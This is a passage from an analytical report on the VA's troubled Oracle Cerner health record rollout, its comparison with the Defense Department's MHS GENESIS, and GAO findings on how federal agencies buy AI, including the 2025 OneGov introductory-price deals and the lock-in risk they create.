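VA had known about other pharmacy problems for longer. A safety team identified them in Spokane in May 2021, but VA OIG (2024) told Congress that VA's leaders still deployed the system at four more medical centers. In Columbus, one of the four, the known problems were a factor in 32 percent of pharmacy safety reports over the following 11 months. Nurses there also used a "complete" button when reviewing patients' medications, without realizing that it could remove long-term drugs from the active list. Staff had to recheck more than 1,000 canceled orders for nearly 550 patients. The pharmacy hired nine more clinical pharmacists, a 62 percent increase, to handle the extra work.

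### 360 outages, slowdowns and malfunctions

The first five sites also had many visible failures. VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System Major Performance Incidents* (2024) counted 360 failures lasting at least half an hour between October 2020 and August 2022, totaling about 893 hours. Oracle was responsible for 269 of them and VA for 91.

In a longer count that ran through March 2024 and included incidents as short as one minute, VA OIG recorded 826 incidents. Only 27 involved a full outage. In the others, the system ran slowly or some part of it did not work.

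The auditors examined 35 incidents closely. Poorly controlled system changes caused 18 of them and gaps in monitoring caused five, and these 23 accounted for 77 percent of the hours of disruption in the sample. Many of the causes were mundane. In March 2022, a stray special character in an update damaged the login credentials of 872 users in Spokane and kept them out of part of the system for ten hours. In May, a security certificate expired because it was missing from Oracle's tool for tracking expiration dates. VA caused one of the August incidents when a browser update blocked a dental application, even though the problem was already known.

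The longest incident also began in Spokane, on March 3, 2022, when staff found other patients' notes and lab results in the charts they opened. The vendor gave the first report a low priority, and three more reports arrived that day. The vendor took more than 21 hours to raise the priority according to VA's records, but about 40 minutes according to its own. The hospital's director told staff to stop using the system and to treat all electronic patient data as corrupted. The disruption lasted 27 hours, about a quarter of all the hours in the sample.

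Clinicians had poor backups for outages. One read-only viewer could not connect to the new system while it was down. The other showed only records from the past seven days, which was little help with an outpatient last seen months earlier. VA did not finalize national procedures for working without the system until May 2024, three and a half years after the first launch.

Nobody knows how many patients these incidents harmed, because staff report safety events voluntarily and VA had no formal process for linking a report to a particular incident. The figure of 360 measures disruption, so it can't show how many patients were injured.

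### What the 2018 contract left out

VA OIG mainly blamed the original contract for the weak controls over major incidents. The contract's only performance measure for such incidents required the system to be free of outages 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. The measure did not cover partial failures, so the ten hours in which 872 people could not use part of the system did not count against the vendor.

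Other contract terms were missing or vague. Until 2020 the contract did not define a major incident. It required the vendor to act "immediately" but set no time limit for notifying VA. It also did not clearly require the vendor to give VA its analysis of each incident's cause. Reports were incomplete for 20 of the 28 Oracle incidents in the sample, which made it harder for VA to prevent a repeat.

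VA also relied on the vendor's data to calculate what the vendor owed it for poor performance, and had no formal procedure for checking those data. The vendor missed the outage target in five months between November 2020 and March 2022. VA received a credit for each of those months but did not send a formal letter of concern until April 2022.

VA caused some of the problems itself, and better contract terms with Oracle would not have fixed them. In 2021, VA relaxed its own standards for responding to incidents, and then did not enforce them. It took almost nine days to resolve one of the incidents it had caused.

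When VA renegotiated its contract with Oracle in 2023, it raised the uptime target to 99.95 percent. It also required the system to be free of partial failures 95 percent of the time, which still allows 36 hours of them a month. Between April 2023 and September 2024, Oracle met the uptime target in 15 of 18 months and the target for partial failures in 13, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025).

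Neither target would have exposed the unknown queue, because that part of the software was working as designed. To catch such a failure, VA would need to measure how many signed orders reach the right service and how long they take to get there. In January 2026, the news site Nextgov reported that VA had still not fully carried out 32 recommendations on the program, including the inspector general's recommendations on assessing performance problems.

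### What users reported, and the test VA has not run

GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (May 2023), published a month after VA halted the rollout, found that many users felt poorly trained and thought the system had lowered morale and increased burnout. VA had set no goals for user satisfaction, so it had no agreed standard for judging whether the system was good enough to expand. GAO made ten recommendations on training and other preparation for the change, user satisfaction, trouble tickets (users' requests for help) and independent testing.

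VA's later surveys showed clear improvement from a very low starting point:

| Survey statement | September 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The system enables me to deliver high-quality care | 78% disagreed | 47% disagreed |
| The system makes me as efficient as possible | 5% agreed | 13% agreed |
| I am satisfied with the system overall | Not asked | 69% disagreed |

About 2,090 users answered the survey in 2022 and 1,670 in 2024. The surveys cover only people who chose to respond, but GAO also interviewed 71 users in 2023 and 2024 and got similar results. Of those 71 users, 60 were dissatisfied. When asked how their experience had changed since April 2023, 21 of the 71 said it had improved, 34 saw no change and 11 said it had become worse.

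VA had not finished its survey by November, so there are no comparable results yet for the 13 hospitals that switched in 2026. The new results will be hard to compare with the earlier ones unless VA reports these hospitals separately, because their staff started with a better version of the software and never went through the problems of 2020 to 2022.

Oracle also improved at resolving trouble tickets on time, but only on one of the contract's two measures. The first requires it to resolve a set share of tickets within a target time, such as every critical ticket within five hours. Oracle often missed these targets before July 2023 but met them consistently from September 2023, when VA began charging it for missing them. The second measure is an outer limit that no ticket may exceed, up to 60 days for less urgent problems. Oracle kept missing that limit, and VA had attached no penalty to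 it. The pattern suggests that the penalties worked, although VA was making many other improvements at the time. It also means that Oracle could leave the hardest problems open without penalty, and these may include some of the most dangerous.

GAO's recommendation on testing is the one most relevant to silent failures. GAO asked VA for an independent operational assessment, which tests how well the system works for its real users in real working conditions. VA had planned one but dropped it. In late 2024, VA officials told GAO that the department had not approved the money, and pointed to other independent checks, including tests with users. As of August 2026, VA still had no plans to do the assessment.

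In an operational test, someone could place orders the way a busy clinician does and then check whether each patient got an appointment. Such a test would have had a good chance of exposing the unknown queue in Spokane before it harmed anyone.

In August 2026, GAO counted all ten of its May 2023 recommendations as open, though VA had partly carried out four of them. By November, VA had completed three more of GAO's recommendations on the program, so at least seven of the ten were still open.

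### The calls for a pause in November 2026

The VA physicians' and dentists' association asked VA to pause converting hospitals to its new health record system. It also asked for independent reviews of patient safety and for fixes at the sites already using the system (Graham, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system rollouts*, November 2, 2026).

Two weeks later, a former Oracle employee made a more serious charge. She alleges that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk, according to *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026). Her allegation deserves an investigation because VA's leaders pressed ahead in 2022 despite warnings from their own safety team, but one person's allegation should not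 count as evidence that the new sites are unsafe.

VA points to the good results that it has reported from the 2026 sites. Oracle has defended the system with similar figures. In 2024 Sicilia said that the sites then in use had no backlog of prescriptions, and that three of the five had none waiting longer than a week, according to MDedge's *Could EHR Pharmacy Errors Put Veterans at Risk?*

These claims may well be true, but they do not settle the question the association raised, because figures for outages, tickets and prescription backlogs can be good while a fault goes undetected. The unknown queue was still losing orders when the program's director considered the work on it finished, and nobody noticed the wrong drug codes for more than two years.

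The case for an independent review is stronger than the case for a pause. A pause would protect patients at the next hospitals from any hidden fault, but it would also prolong the period when two systems have to exchange medication data, which has itself caused errors. A review could start while the rollout continues. Reviewers could sample orders from each of the 13 new sites and follow them from the clinician's signature to the completed test or visit. If many orders were missing, VA would have a strong reason to postpone the conversions due in January.

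## The same software at the Defense Department

MHS GENESIS, the Defense Department's health record system, uses Millennium, the Cerner product that VA also bought. It reached the last of the military's hospitals and clinics in March 2024, when VA had converted only six sites. Comparing the two programs shows how different buyers fared with nearly the same software. GAO counted more than 700 military hospitals and clinics, which care for about 9.5 million people, and more than 171,000 users of the system. DVIDS, the military's media service, reports 3,628 facilities, evidently using a broader definition.

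### Leidos as integrator

In July 2015, the Defense Department awarded a $4.3 billion contract to the Leidos Partnership for Defense Health, a team led by Leidos. Leidos is the integrator, the company that combines other firms' products into a working system. Cerner supplies the clinical software, Henry Schein supplies a dental module called Dentrix, and Orion Health supplies the engine that exchanges most of the data with outside systems. VA instead contracted directly with Cerner, which both sold it the software and served as the main contractor for installing it.

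In 2018 the department added $1.2 billion to the contract to bring in the Coast Guard and create a standard configuration shared with VA. The contract's new total, $5.5 billion, is not comparable with VA's life cycle estimates. GAO judged the military program's own cost estimate unreliable in 2022, and the department had not finished a new one by March 2024. The two departments' costs per hospital therefore cannot be reliably compared.

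### What the testers found

The system went live at four sites in Washington State in 2017: Fairchild Air Force Base in February, a naval clinic at Oak Harbor in July, a naval hospital at Bremerton in September and Madigan Army Medical Center in October.

The Defense Department then ran the kind of operational test that VA dropped from its plans. Between September and December, the Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), a military testing organization, watched in person or through screen recordings as staff at the first three sites treated real patients. The testers divided the work into tasks, such as admitting a patient or updating a vaccine record. A task passed if users succeeded at least 90 percent of the time and reported no critical or major problem with it. Of the 197 tasks, 110 passed.

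The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviewed the results, and its *Military Healthcare System (MHS) GENESIS Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E) Report* (2018) called the system "neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable." A system is effective if people can do their jobs with it, and suitable if its usability, reliability, training and support let them keep doing so day after day.

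Pharmacies needed 45 minutes or more to fill prescriptions that had taken 15 to 20. Logging in took 3 to 20 minutes. Some clinicians saw fewer patients a day despite working overtime. Some lab results did not appear, and some referrals did not go through, so staff phoned to check whether they had arrived. The testers recorded seven outages in five weeks, totaling about 32 hours. By the end of November, users had sent the help desk 14,383 requests, and more than 6,000 were still open in mid-December.

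Users rated the system's usability at 37 out of 100, well below the usual threshold of 70. Their ratings had fallen by about five points since the launch, although people normally find software easier with practice. DOT&E also found that poor usability predicted a heavier workload even after accounting for how users rated their training, so better training alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

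In a report issued on April 30, 2018, DOT&E recommended that the department delay further sites until JITC had finished testing and the program office had corrected the deficiencies. VA signed its own contract with Cerner in May.

### The pause and the return to deployment

The program office had already postponed the test at Madigan to make repairs. It closed 118 of the 209 problem reports from the first three sites, and the contractor upgraded the core software in April 2018. JITC then tested the system at Madigan, and again in 2020 at the next group of hospitals and clinics.

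| Test | Sites | Tasks passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2017 | Three sites in Washington State | 56% | Neither effective nor suitable |
| June–July 2018 | Madigan | 45% | Neither effective nor suitable |
| January–February 2020 | Four sites in California and Idaho | 78% | Effective for basic work in ordinary clinics, not suitable |

Madigan is a larger hospital with specialties that the first three sites lacked, so its low score does not mean that the repairs had made the system worse. Still, DOT&E found that the system worked well in only 18 of Madigan's 70 clinical areas, and testers posing as attackers broke through its cyber defenses in three different ways.

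After the first verdict, the program office was still confident it would finish in 2022, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD's Electronic Health Record Genesis Faces 'Manageable' Hiccups*. It resumed deployment in September 2019, 23 months after Madigan's launch, although no test had yet found the system effective or suitable. DOT&E had advised it to resolve all high-priority problems first. More than a hundred of those problems from the earlier tests were still open a year later.

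The 2020 test nevertheless found progress. Pharmacies passed 13 of 14 tasks, up from 4 of 15 in 2018. But 13 percent of the data on patients' allergies, immunizations and medications did not transfer correctly from the old systems. DOT&E's *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)*, the program's entry in the office's annual report for 2020, warned that VA might have similar trouble. It recommended that VA let the military's testers help at its early sites, which began opening that October.

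By late April 2021, nearly six years after the contract award, the military system had reached about 41,600 of 201,400 planned users. The department intended to move the rest onto it by the end of 2023, at more than five times its earlier pace, a schedule GAO called far more aggressive than the previous one. GAO also counted 288 unresolved problems from the tests, about half of them critical or major. The program office and the testers had been unable to agree on when to do more testing or who would pay for it.

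The department finished within three months of its target. This is the best precedent for VA's plan to more than double its own pace, but only for speed. After the last hospital had switched, DOT&E was still recommending, in its entry for 2024, a further test of whether the system was effective and suitable.

### What explains the faster rollout

The military program differed from VA's in its testers, deployment in waves, integrator, clinics and command structure. Any of these differences could have helped, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

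Independent testing has the clearest documented effect. DOT&E advises the secretary of defense and approves the test plans, and JITC must retest a problem before the program office can close the report on it. GAO linked the program office's repairs directly to JITC's findings. When JITC rechecked earlier problems in 2020, it confirmed that 80 percent of them were fixed. But the testers could not stop the rollout, and the department went ahead in 2019 despite their advice.

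The department converted its sites in 24 waves. No source attributes the result to the waves themselves, but DOT&E's entry for 2021 credits "Pay It Forward," a practice in which experienced staff from other military hospitals and clinics went to help new users during each wave. DOT&E called the practice successful, although many users never received this help and 72 percent of those surveyed rated their training poorly.

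The arrangement with Leidos is a difference, but no source credits it with the faster rollout. In principle, an integrator can replace a weak component without replacing the whole system. One weak component was Dentrix, the dental module, which became so slow in 2019 that the department switched off a link between it and the rest of the record. The program office blamed the vendor's "systemic inability to deliver fundamental capability on schedule and on budget," according to GAO, and began looking for alternatives with Leidos. In January 2026 the department reported that no product on the market met all its dental requirements, so having an integrator did not protect it from lock-in.

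The tests offer little evidence that military clinics were more uniform than VA's. DOT&E found in 2018 that each hospital had its own way of working, which sometimes conflicted with the standard processes built into the software. It urged the surgeons general of the military services to back common procedures and training. The department evidently had to create much of any uniformity it later had.

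Commanders can also order their staff to adopt new procedures, and GAO says hospital commanders' duties include giving guidance on new ways of working. No source connects this authority to the speed of the rollout. The authority also has limits, as when Madigan resisted the use of its facilities for simulated cyberattacks. Authority over users might also speed up a rollout without improving the system, because unhappy users would have less power to delay it.

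### Problems that outlasted the rollout

A contractor compared the military's 2023 user survey with results from private-sector users of the same commercial product and from users of the military's old systems.

| Share of users who agreed | MHS GENESIS, 2023 | Private sector, 2023 | Old military systems, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enables high-quality care | 29% | 50% | 46% |
| It allows patient-centered care | 39% | 46% | 56% |
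| It makes me as efficient as possible | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| It responds as fast as I expect | 21% | 40% | 31% |
| Downtime was not a problem | 49% | 67% | 45% |

Only 4.6 percent of military users answered the 2023 survey, so the percentages are imprecise, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the military's system scored below the private sector's on every question. Military users were somewhat less dissatisfied with efficiency than VA users were. In 2024, 13 percent of VA users agreed that the system helped them work efficiently. Only about a third of private-sector users agreed, so part of the dissatisfaction probably comes from the software itself.

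Downtime improved the most. The share of military users who said it was not a problem rose from 25 to 49 percent in a year. Much of the earlier trouble came from outside Cerner's software. During the 2020 test, the system was available 89 percent of the time, and the Pentagon's database of who is eligible for care caused nearly half of the downtime. In late 2022, that database was still missing its availability target of 97 percent, and staff had to enter patients' details by hand. By July 2023, it had run for almost ten weeks without interruption.

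In January 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations from its 2024 review as open. The department expected to finish setting targets for user satisfaction by January 2027, almost three years after its last hospital switched. The program's parent office gave a more favorable account, reporting 46 new capabilities in fiscal year 2025 and an "A" safety grade from Leapfrog, a nonprofit that rates hospitals, at 73 percent of military treatment facilities (DHMS, 2026). Leapfrog grades a hospital as a whole, so its grades are weak evidence about the software.

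### The unknown queue in military hospitals

VA's lost orders prompted the Defense Department's inspector general to look for the same fault in MHS GENESIS, and auditors found it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) counted 347,918 scheduling requests that went to the military's unknown queue between January 2021 and December 2023. As at VA, the software accepted the clinician's order without a warning. The Defense Health Agency was responsible for guidance on the queue but did not require anyone to monitor it, because its chief health informatics officer did not believe the queue affected patient care. Clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know the queue existed.

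The auditors checked 110 requests from those two hospitals. Patients had received care in 93 cases, and patients or staff had canceled 13. The auditors could not tell what had happened in the remaining four. Clinicians said patients got care because the order stayed in their charts even when the scheduling request went astray.

This result is better than what the VA reviews found, but it does not rule out harm elsewhere. If one request in a hundred led to missed care, a random sample of 106 would include none of those requests about a third of the time. One percent of the whole queue would be nearly 3,500 requests. The auditors did not extend their result even to the other requests at the two hospitals, because they doubted that the queue data were complete. They also reported whether patients received care but not how long they waited, and most of the harm at VA came from delay.

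The DoD Office of Inspector General asked the agency to review the queue at least every quarter and to warn clinicians before a request went there. The agency offered to retrain local staff to run a report and to investigate whether a warning was feasible. The inspector general considered both answers inadequate. Cerner had added such a warning at VA more than three years earlier.

The military's experience also weakens the case that any operational test at VA would have caught the lost orders. JITC had tested the system three times by 2020. The testers noted missing referrals, and DOT&E warned that menus listing every facility's options would become unmanageable. But the testers scored tasks mainly by whether the user succeeded, so they would probably have counted a task as a success if the system had accepted the clinician's order.

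### Two buyers in one hospital

The Captain James A. Lovell Federal Health Care Center in North Chicago, which VA and the Defense Department have run jointly since 2010, is the only place where they installed the system together. It served about 50,000 enrolled veterans and 40,000 Navy recruits in fiscal year 2023, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Lovell Federal Healthcare System in North Chicago, Illinois* (2026). VA exempted the center from the 2023 halt because the military was continuing its own rollout, an official from the inspector general's office said in Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs' IG offers advice for troubled electronic health record*.

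Leidos was mainly responsible for the installation, while Oracle handled VA's separate tasks, such as training staff in VA's version. Leidos identified 69 topics on which the departments' procedures or software settings differed. The departments chose a common approach for 31 and kept separate ones for 38. The hospital has one physical pharmacy, for example, but its staff must switch between two pharmacies in the software because the departments have different drug costs, copayments and billing systems. The dental clinic needed two computers at each workstation to run both departments' dental software.

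Officials attributed the separate arrangements to legal and policy barriers and a lack of time and resources. When GAO asked which laws and policies were barriers, they did not name any. As of January 2026, the Defense Department planned to identify those laws and policies by October.

In March 2024 the hospital had filled only 71 of the 135 positions meant to support the new system. A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company, also affected tests of the system's connections, according to Nextgov's *Change Healthcare attack delayed EHR testing at Chicago site, VA watchdog says* (2025). The VA Office of Inspector General's *Documentation Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record (EHR) Interface Testing* (2025) found gaps in the records of those tests.

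The system went live at Lovell on March 9, 2024. Seventeen days later, VA's under secretary for health, Shereef Elnahal, called it "the most successful deployment we've had," MeriTalk reported. It was early to judge, and VA's five previous sites had set a low standard. Leidos and the military's experience may have contributed to the better start, but VA had also spent 11 months improving the software by then, and one site isn't enough to separate these explanations.

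### What a comparison of two buyers can establish

The military's rollout shows that a large federal health system can install this software everywhere, so the product alone does not explain why VA stalled. Failures at both departments, such as the unknown queue and poor usability, point to the product or to weaknesses they share. The private-sector survey helps distinguish between these two explanations, because its respondents used the same product without a federal buyer.

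The comparison cannot establish which of the military's advantages mattered most, because the two programs differed in at least five ways, as well as in their patients, old systems and starting dates. The programs were also not independent. VA began three years later and could learn from the military's mistakes, and by 2020 the military's software upgrades included functions that VA needed.

The gap between the military and VA was much smaller in users' ratings of the software's efficiency than in the pace of the rollout. The military had converted all its hospitals less than nine years after signing its contract, while VA had converted about one in nine of its hospitals after more than eight years.

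## How agencies are buying AI: thirteen purchases and the low introductory prices

Agencies buying AI face several of the problems that damaged the health record programs, including vague requirements, missing contract terms and too few staff who understand the product. The main evidence is GAO's April 2026 study of AI purchases. But the prices have been very different so far. VA's health record contract started with a ceiling of about $10 billion, while in August 2025 three leading AI companies offered their models to the federal government for a dollar or less per agency or user. Two of those offers ended in the fall of 2026, and their replacements charge by use.

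### What GAO examined

GAO studied 13 purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), GSA and VA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They also spoke to officials at the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on methods for testing AI.

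| Agency | Purchase | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Advanced Network Anomaly Alerting | Flags unusual activity on computer networks |
| DHS | Geospatial Damage Assessments | Estimates disaster damage to buildings from aerial images |
| DHS | Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities | Helps write plans to reduce damage from disasters |
| DHS | TSA PreCheck Touchless Identity | Compares faces at airport security |
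| Defense | NIPRGPT | Provides a chatbot for the department |
| Defense | Cyclops | Improves targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle |
| Defense | Project Linchpin | Provides the Army with AI infrastructure and testing |
| Defense | Maven | Picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess |
| GSA | Maintenance system chatbot | Helps staff with questions about facilities |
| GSA | USAi | Gives agencies access to several companies' models |
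| VA | Automated Decision Support | Helps assess veterans' benefit claims |
| VA | Persyst | Helps detect seizures |
| VA | SoKat | Looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses |

GAO picked these purchases for variety in the type of AI, the type of contract and the effect on the public. For the civilian agencies, it worked mainly from public inventories of AI uses. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory, so GAO chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. At least three of the 13 tools are no longer in use, but this should not be read as a failure rate, because GAO deliberately included purchases at every stage up to retirement.

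Only four of the 13 use generative AI, which writes text or creates images: the disaster planning tool, the two chatbots and USAi. Most of the others recognize images or find patterns in data. All 44 agreements also predate the frontier AI companies' summer 2025 deals, which GAO covered only briefly. The study is therefore better evidence about how agencies buy AI than about the frontier models themselves.

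### Six problems that officials described

GAO collected the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, sorted them into six areas and then confirmed that all five agencies faced each one. This method partly explains why the agencies agree, and GAO did not measure the money or time lost to each problem, so the individual cases are more informative.

One problem is a shortage of technical experts. Officials in charge of VA's Automated Decision Support told GAO that they struggled to set good evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to compare bids, because they had too little technical expertise. Without good factors, an agency may choose the company that writes the best proposal over the one with the best software. At the DHS agency responsible for cybersecurity, a shortage of data scientists and security specialists delayed work on a purchase. This shortage probably makes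 the other five problems worse, because the same experts help write requirements, plan tests and check a vendor's work.

Agencies also have trouble securing rights to data. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, bought software that estimates damage to buildings from aerial images. It did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the software's results with other federal agencies or the states. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and program managers to settle what rights they needed, and still wanted more training afterward.

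Slow contracting is also a problem. VA leaders blamed the two-year wait for a new contract on market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year. By the time the contract is signed, they said, the technology is no longer innovative. Officials at Project Linchpin said the Army's usual practice of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit a product that changes every few months.

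Maven shows the risk of buying quickly. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the program depended on, because the contracts did not specify what those deliveries had to achieve. Maven's managers responded by adding performance measures to later contracts. VA's 2018 contract with Cerner had gaps similar to those in Maven's early contracts.

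FEMA also tried to save time when it bought generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. It ordered from an existing contract instead of waiting for a new one. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so the agency could not require the vendor to test the planning features after the award. Even an agency that can require tests may not know which ones to ask for. NIST officials told GAO that AI products vary so much that no well-defined, universal tests exist yet.

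Sometimes an agency gets AI it did not ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. GAO warned that a purchase like this may lack terms for AI, leaving the agency exposed to unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. Public inventories may also miss such tools. When GAO was choosing its sample, one agency's leaders told it about a recent use of AI that was not in the public inventory.

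The last problem is price. The Army received proposals for AI targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials calculated that the licenses would cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. That total implies a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for a cheaper form of license. Project Linchpin's officials said other buyers often underestimate the total cost because they count training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it for years.

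The Army could say no because it had not yet built the vehicle around one company's software. VA did not have that freedom when it negotiated with Oracle in the middle of its rollout. An agency is in much less danger from a high price quoted before it depends on a product than from a moderate price quoted afterward.

The cases also show a conflict between speed and control. A new contract lets an agency write its own terms for data and testing, but it can take so long that the product is out of date. With Maven and FEMA's planning tool, agencies avoided the wait by giving up some of those terms. Standard clauses that agencies could copy into existing contracts would ease this conflict, and officials told GAO they would welcome them.

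### The lessons that nobody had to record

GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB had called on agencies to share such knowledge, including standard contract clauses, through an online repository that GSA would develop. Officials at the four agencies said they were not ready to share it because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons, and GAO confirmed this by checking the policies. Officials at every agency in the study said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

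VA's SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine is the clearest example. VA hired one company to develop it after considering products on GSA's schedules and elsewhere. The software searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. Officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and VA retired it in January 2023, before it went into regular use.

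That was probably a good decision, and stopping a tool still in development costs far less than replacing one that hospitals already rely on. But the officials did not document what they had learned, even though VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. A useful record might have stated how many at-risk veterans existing methods had missed but SoKat had found, how many false alarms it raised and what it cost to run. Without it, staff on later projects cannot tell whether the whole approach was weak or only this version.

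FEMA also failed to record the problems its staff identified with its damage assessment software. Staff had noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor, and FEMA then chose to use the vendor for another 12 months. Without a record, other FEMA staff using the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might not have known to check for these errors. In February 2026, DHS told GAO that FEMA had retired both this tool and the planning tool.

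Some officials did learn from experience. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases, and they studied past costs to prepare a fuller estimate. GSA reused contract terms for USAi that had worked in its earlier AI purchases. But in both cases the lessons stayed mostly with the people who had learned them and would be easy to lose when they changed jobs.

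The unknown queue in the health record software shows how much harm this can do. VA got a warning message added in 2022, but auditors found in 2025 that military hospitals still did not have one. The risk could be greater with AI because so many agencies use the same few models. If one agency finds that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, others using that model are probably exposed to it too. To warn them, a repository of contract clauses would also have to include the faults that agencies found in use.

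All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies, but their replies differed in substance. GAO printed them with the study:

| Agency | What it promised | Its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | To add a section on collecting lessons to its guide for buying AI, and to revise policies as needed | July 31, 2026 |
| VA | To work out a process, then update its policies to specify what staff must submit and when | August 1, 2026 |
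| GSA | To carry out a plan that it did not describe | None |
| Defense | Agreement only | None |

VA's promise comes closest to what GAO requested. DHS proposed adding a section to a guide, which staff could be free to ignore unless the department also makes the practice mandatory. GSA's vague answer matters most because GSA runs the repository and negotiates AI prices for other agencies. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in late April 2026, but the study had come out only two weeks earlier. The DHS and VA deadlines have since passed, and it is unclear whether either department met them.

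### The dollar deals and what replaced them

GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate directly for the whole government, because agencies would otherwise buy the same software separately at different prices. Its August 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made leading AI models almost free. The agreements were due to end on September 30, 2026, and the three companies handled the deadline differently.

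| Company | First offer | When it ended | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage charges until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | October 31, 2026, after one extension | 40% off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, now until February 28, 2027 | No replacement announced as of mid-November |

Agencies pay no platform access fee and have no minimum spend under the new OpenAI agreement, as Will reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). OpenAI also waived a license fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. It opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, raising the number of eligible people to about 23 million. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under the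 earlier agreements, by OpenAI's count, though they may not all have used it regularly.

Anthropic's new terms also have no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Both companies now charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Agencies that hardly use the models will pay very little, but an agency that came to rely on them during the year of introductory pricing will pay far more than a dollar, though still well below the list price.

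Usage charges are fair in that agencies pay for what they consume, but they are hard to budget for. Suppose 1,000 employees have access to a model. At list prices, 950 of them use $4 worth each a month and the other 50 use $800 worth each, perhaps because they give AI agents long tasks. The monthly total is $43,800, which a 50 percent discount cuts to $21,900. The 50 heavy users account for 91 percent of that. If 50 more of the 1,000 employees start working the same way, the monthly bill rises to $41,800, even though the discount and the number of people with access are unchanged.

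Analysts have raised the same concern about private companies. Wilkinson cited a warning from the research firm Gartner that customers struggle to predict costs because vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, said that a few heavy users can cause most of the expense, so successful adoption strains the budget.

A percentage discount also depends on a list price that the vendor sets. If the vendor charges twice as much for its next model, an agency that moves to it pays twice as much per token at the same discount. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of models often cost much more. The OpenAI agreement includes most-favored pricing protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes GSA's page on the deal. Such clauses usually entitle a buyer to a price as good as comparable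 customers get, so they would not protect agencies from an increase that applied to everyone. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two sides will review progress after a year. The data could be very useful if GSA compares them with what agencies achieved.

The renewals left agencies little time to plan. GSA announced the OpenAI terms 20 days before the old price ended and the Anthropic terms four days before. Google's offer expired on a Sunday, and GSA's website didn't show the extension until that Tuesday (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). The federal budget year starts on October 1, so agencies had to plan their 2027 spending before they knew what two of the three products would cost.

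GSA says that OneGov had saved nearly $1.7 billion by September 2026, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. If GSA calculated the AI savings by comparing promotional prices with list prices, the figure is too high, because many agencies would have bought fewer licenses, or none, at full price. The savings figure also doesn't measure whether the tools improved anyone's work.

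### How a low first price creates dependence

A nearly free product can be a good way to find out whether AI is useful, but few managers will hold a competition or prepare a cost estimate for something that costs a dollar. Over the following year, staff get used to the product, save their instructions in it and perhaps connect it to the agency's files. The agency may also cancel other tools that do the same job. When the price goes up, the agency must either pay it or give up something its staff use every day.

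The cost of switching determines how much a vendor can later charge. Suppose a competitor's model would cost an agency $2 million a year, and moving to it would cost $3 million in staff time, new connections and testing. Switching would then cost $7 million over two years. The current vendor can charge nearly $3.5 million a year, about 75 percent more than its competitor, and the agency would still save nothing over those two years by leaving. A vendor that expects to charge this much later can afford to give away the first year.

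Microsoft's free security upgrades are the best-known precedent in federal IT for low introductory prices. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that the company had pledged $150 million in technical services to the government in 2021, after President Biden asked technology companies to help protect agencies from cyberattacks. Microsoft let agencies use a more expensive version of its software free for a limited time and sent consultants to install it. Former employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because switching to a competitor's products would be expensive and disruptive, and that the plan worked very well.

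Microsoft replied that its sole goal had been to meet the administration's urgent request for help against foreign hackers. It said that agencies had no obligation to buy the upgrades and were free to turn to other vendors. That may well be true, and the upgrades may have improved security. But an agency can be legally free to leave and still find that leaving costs too much, whatever the vendor intended.

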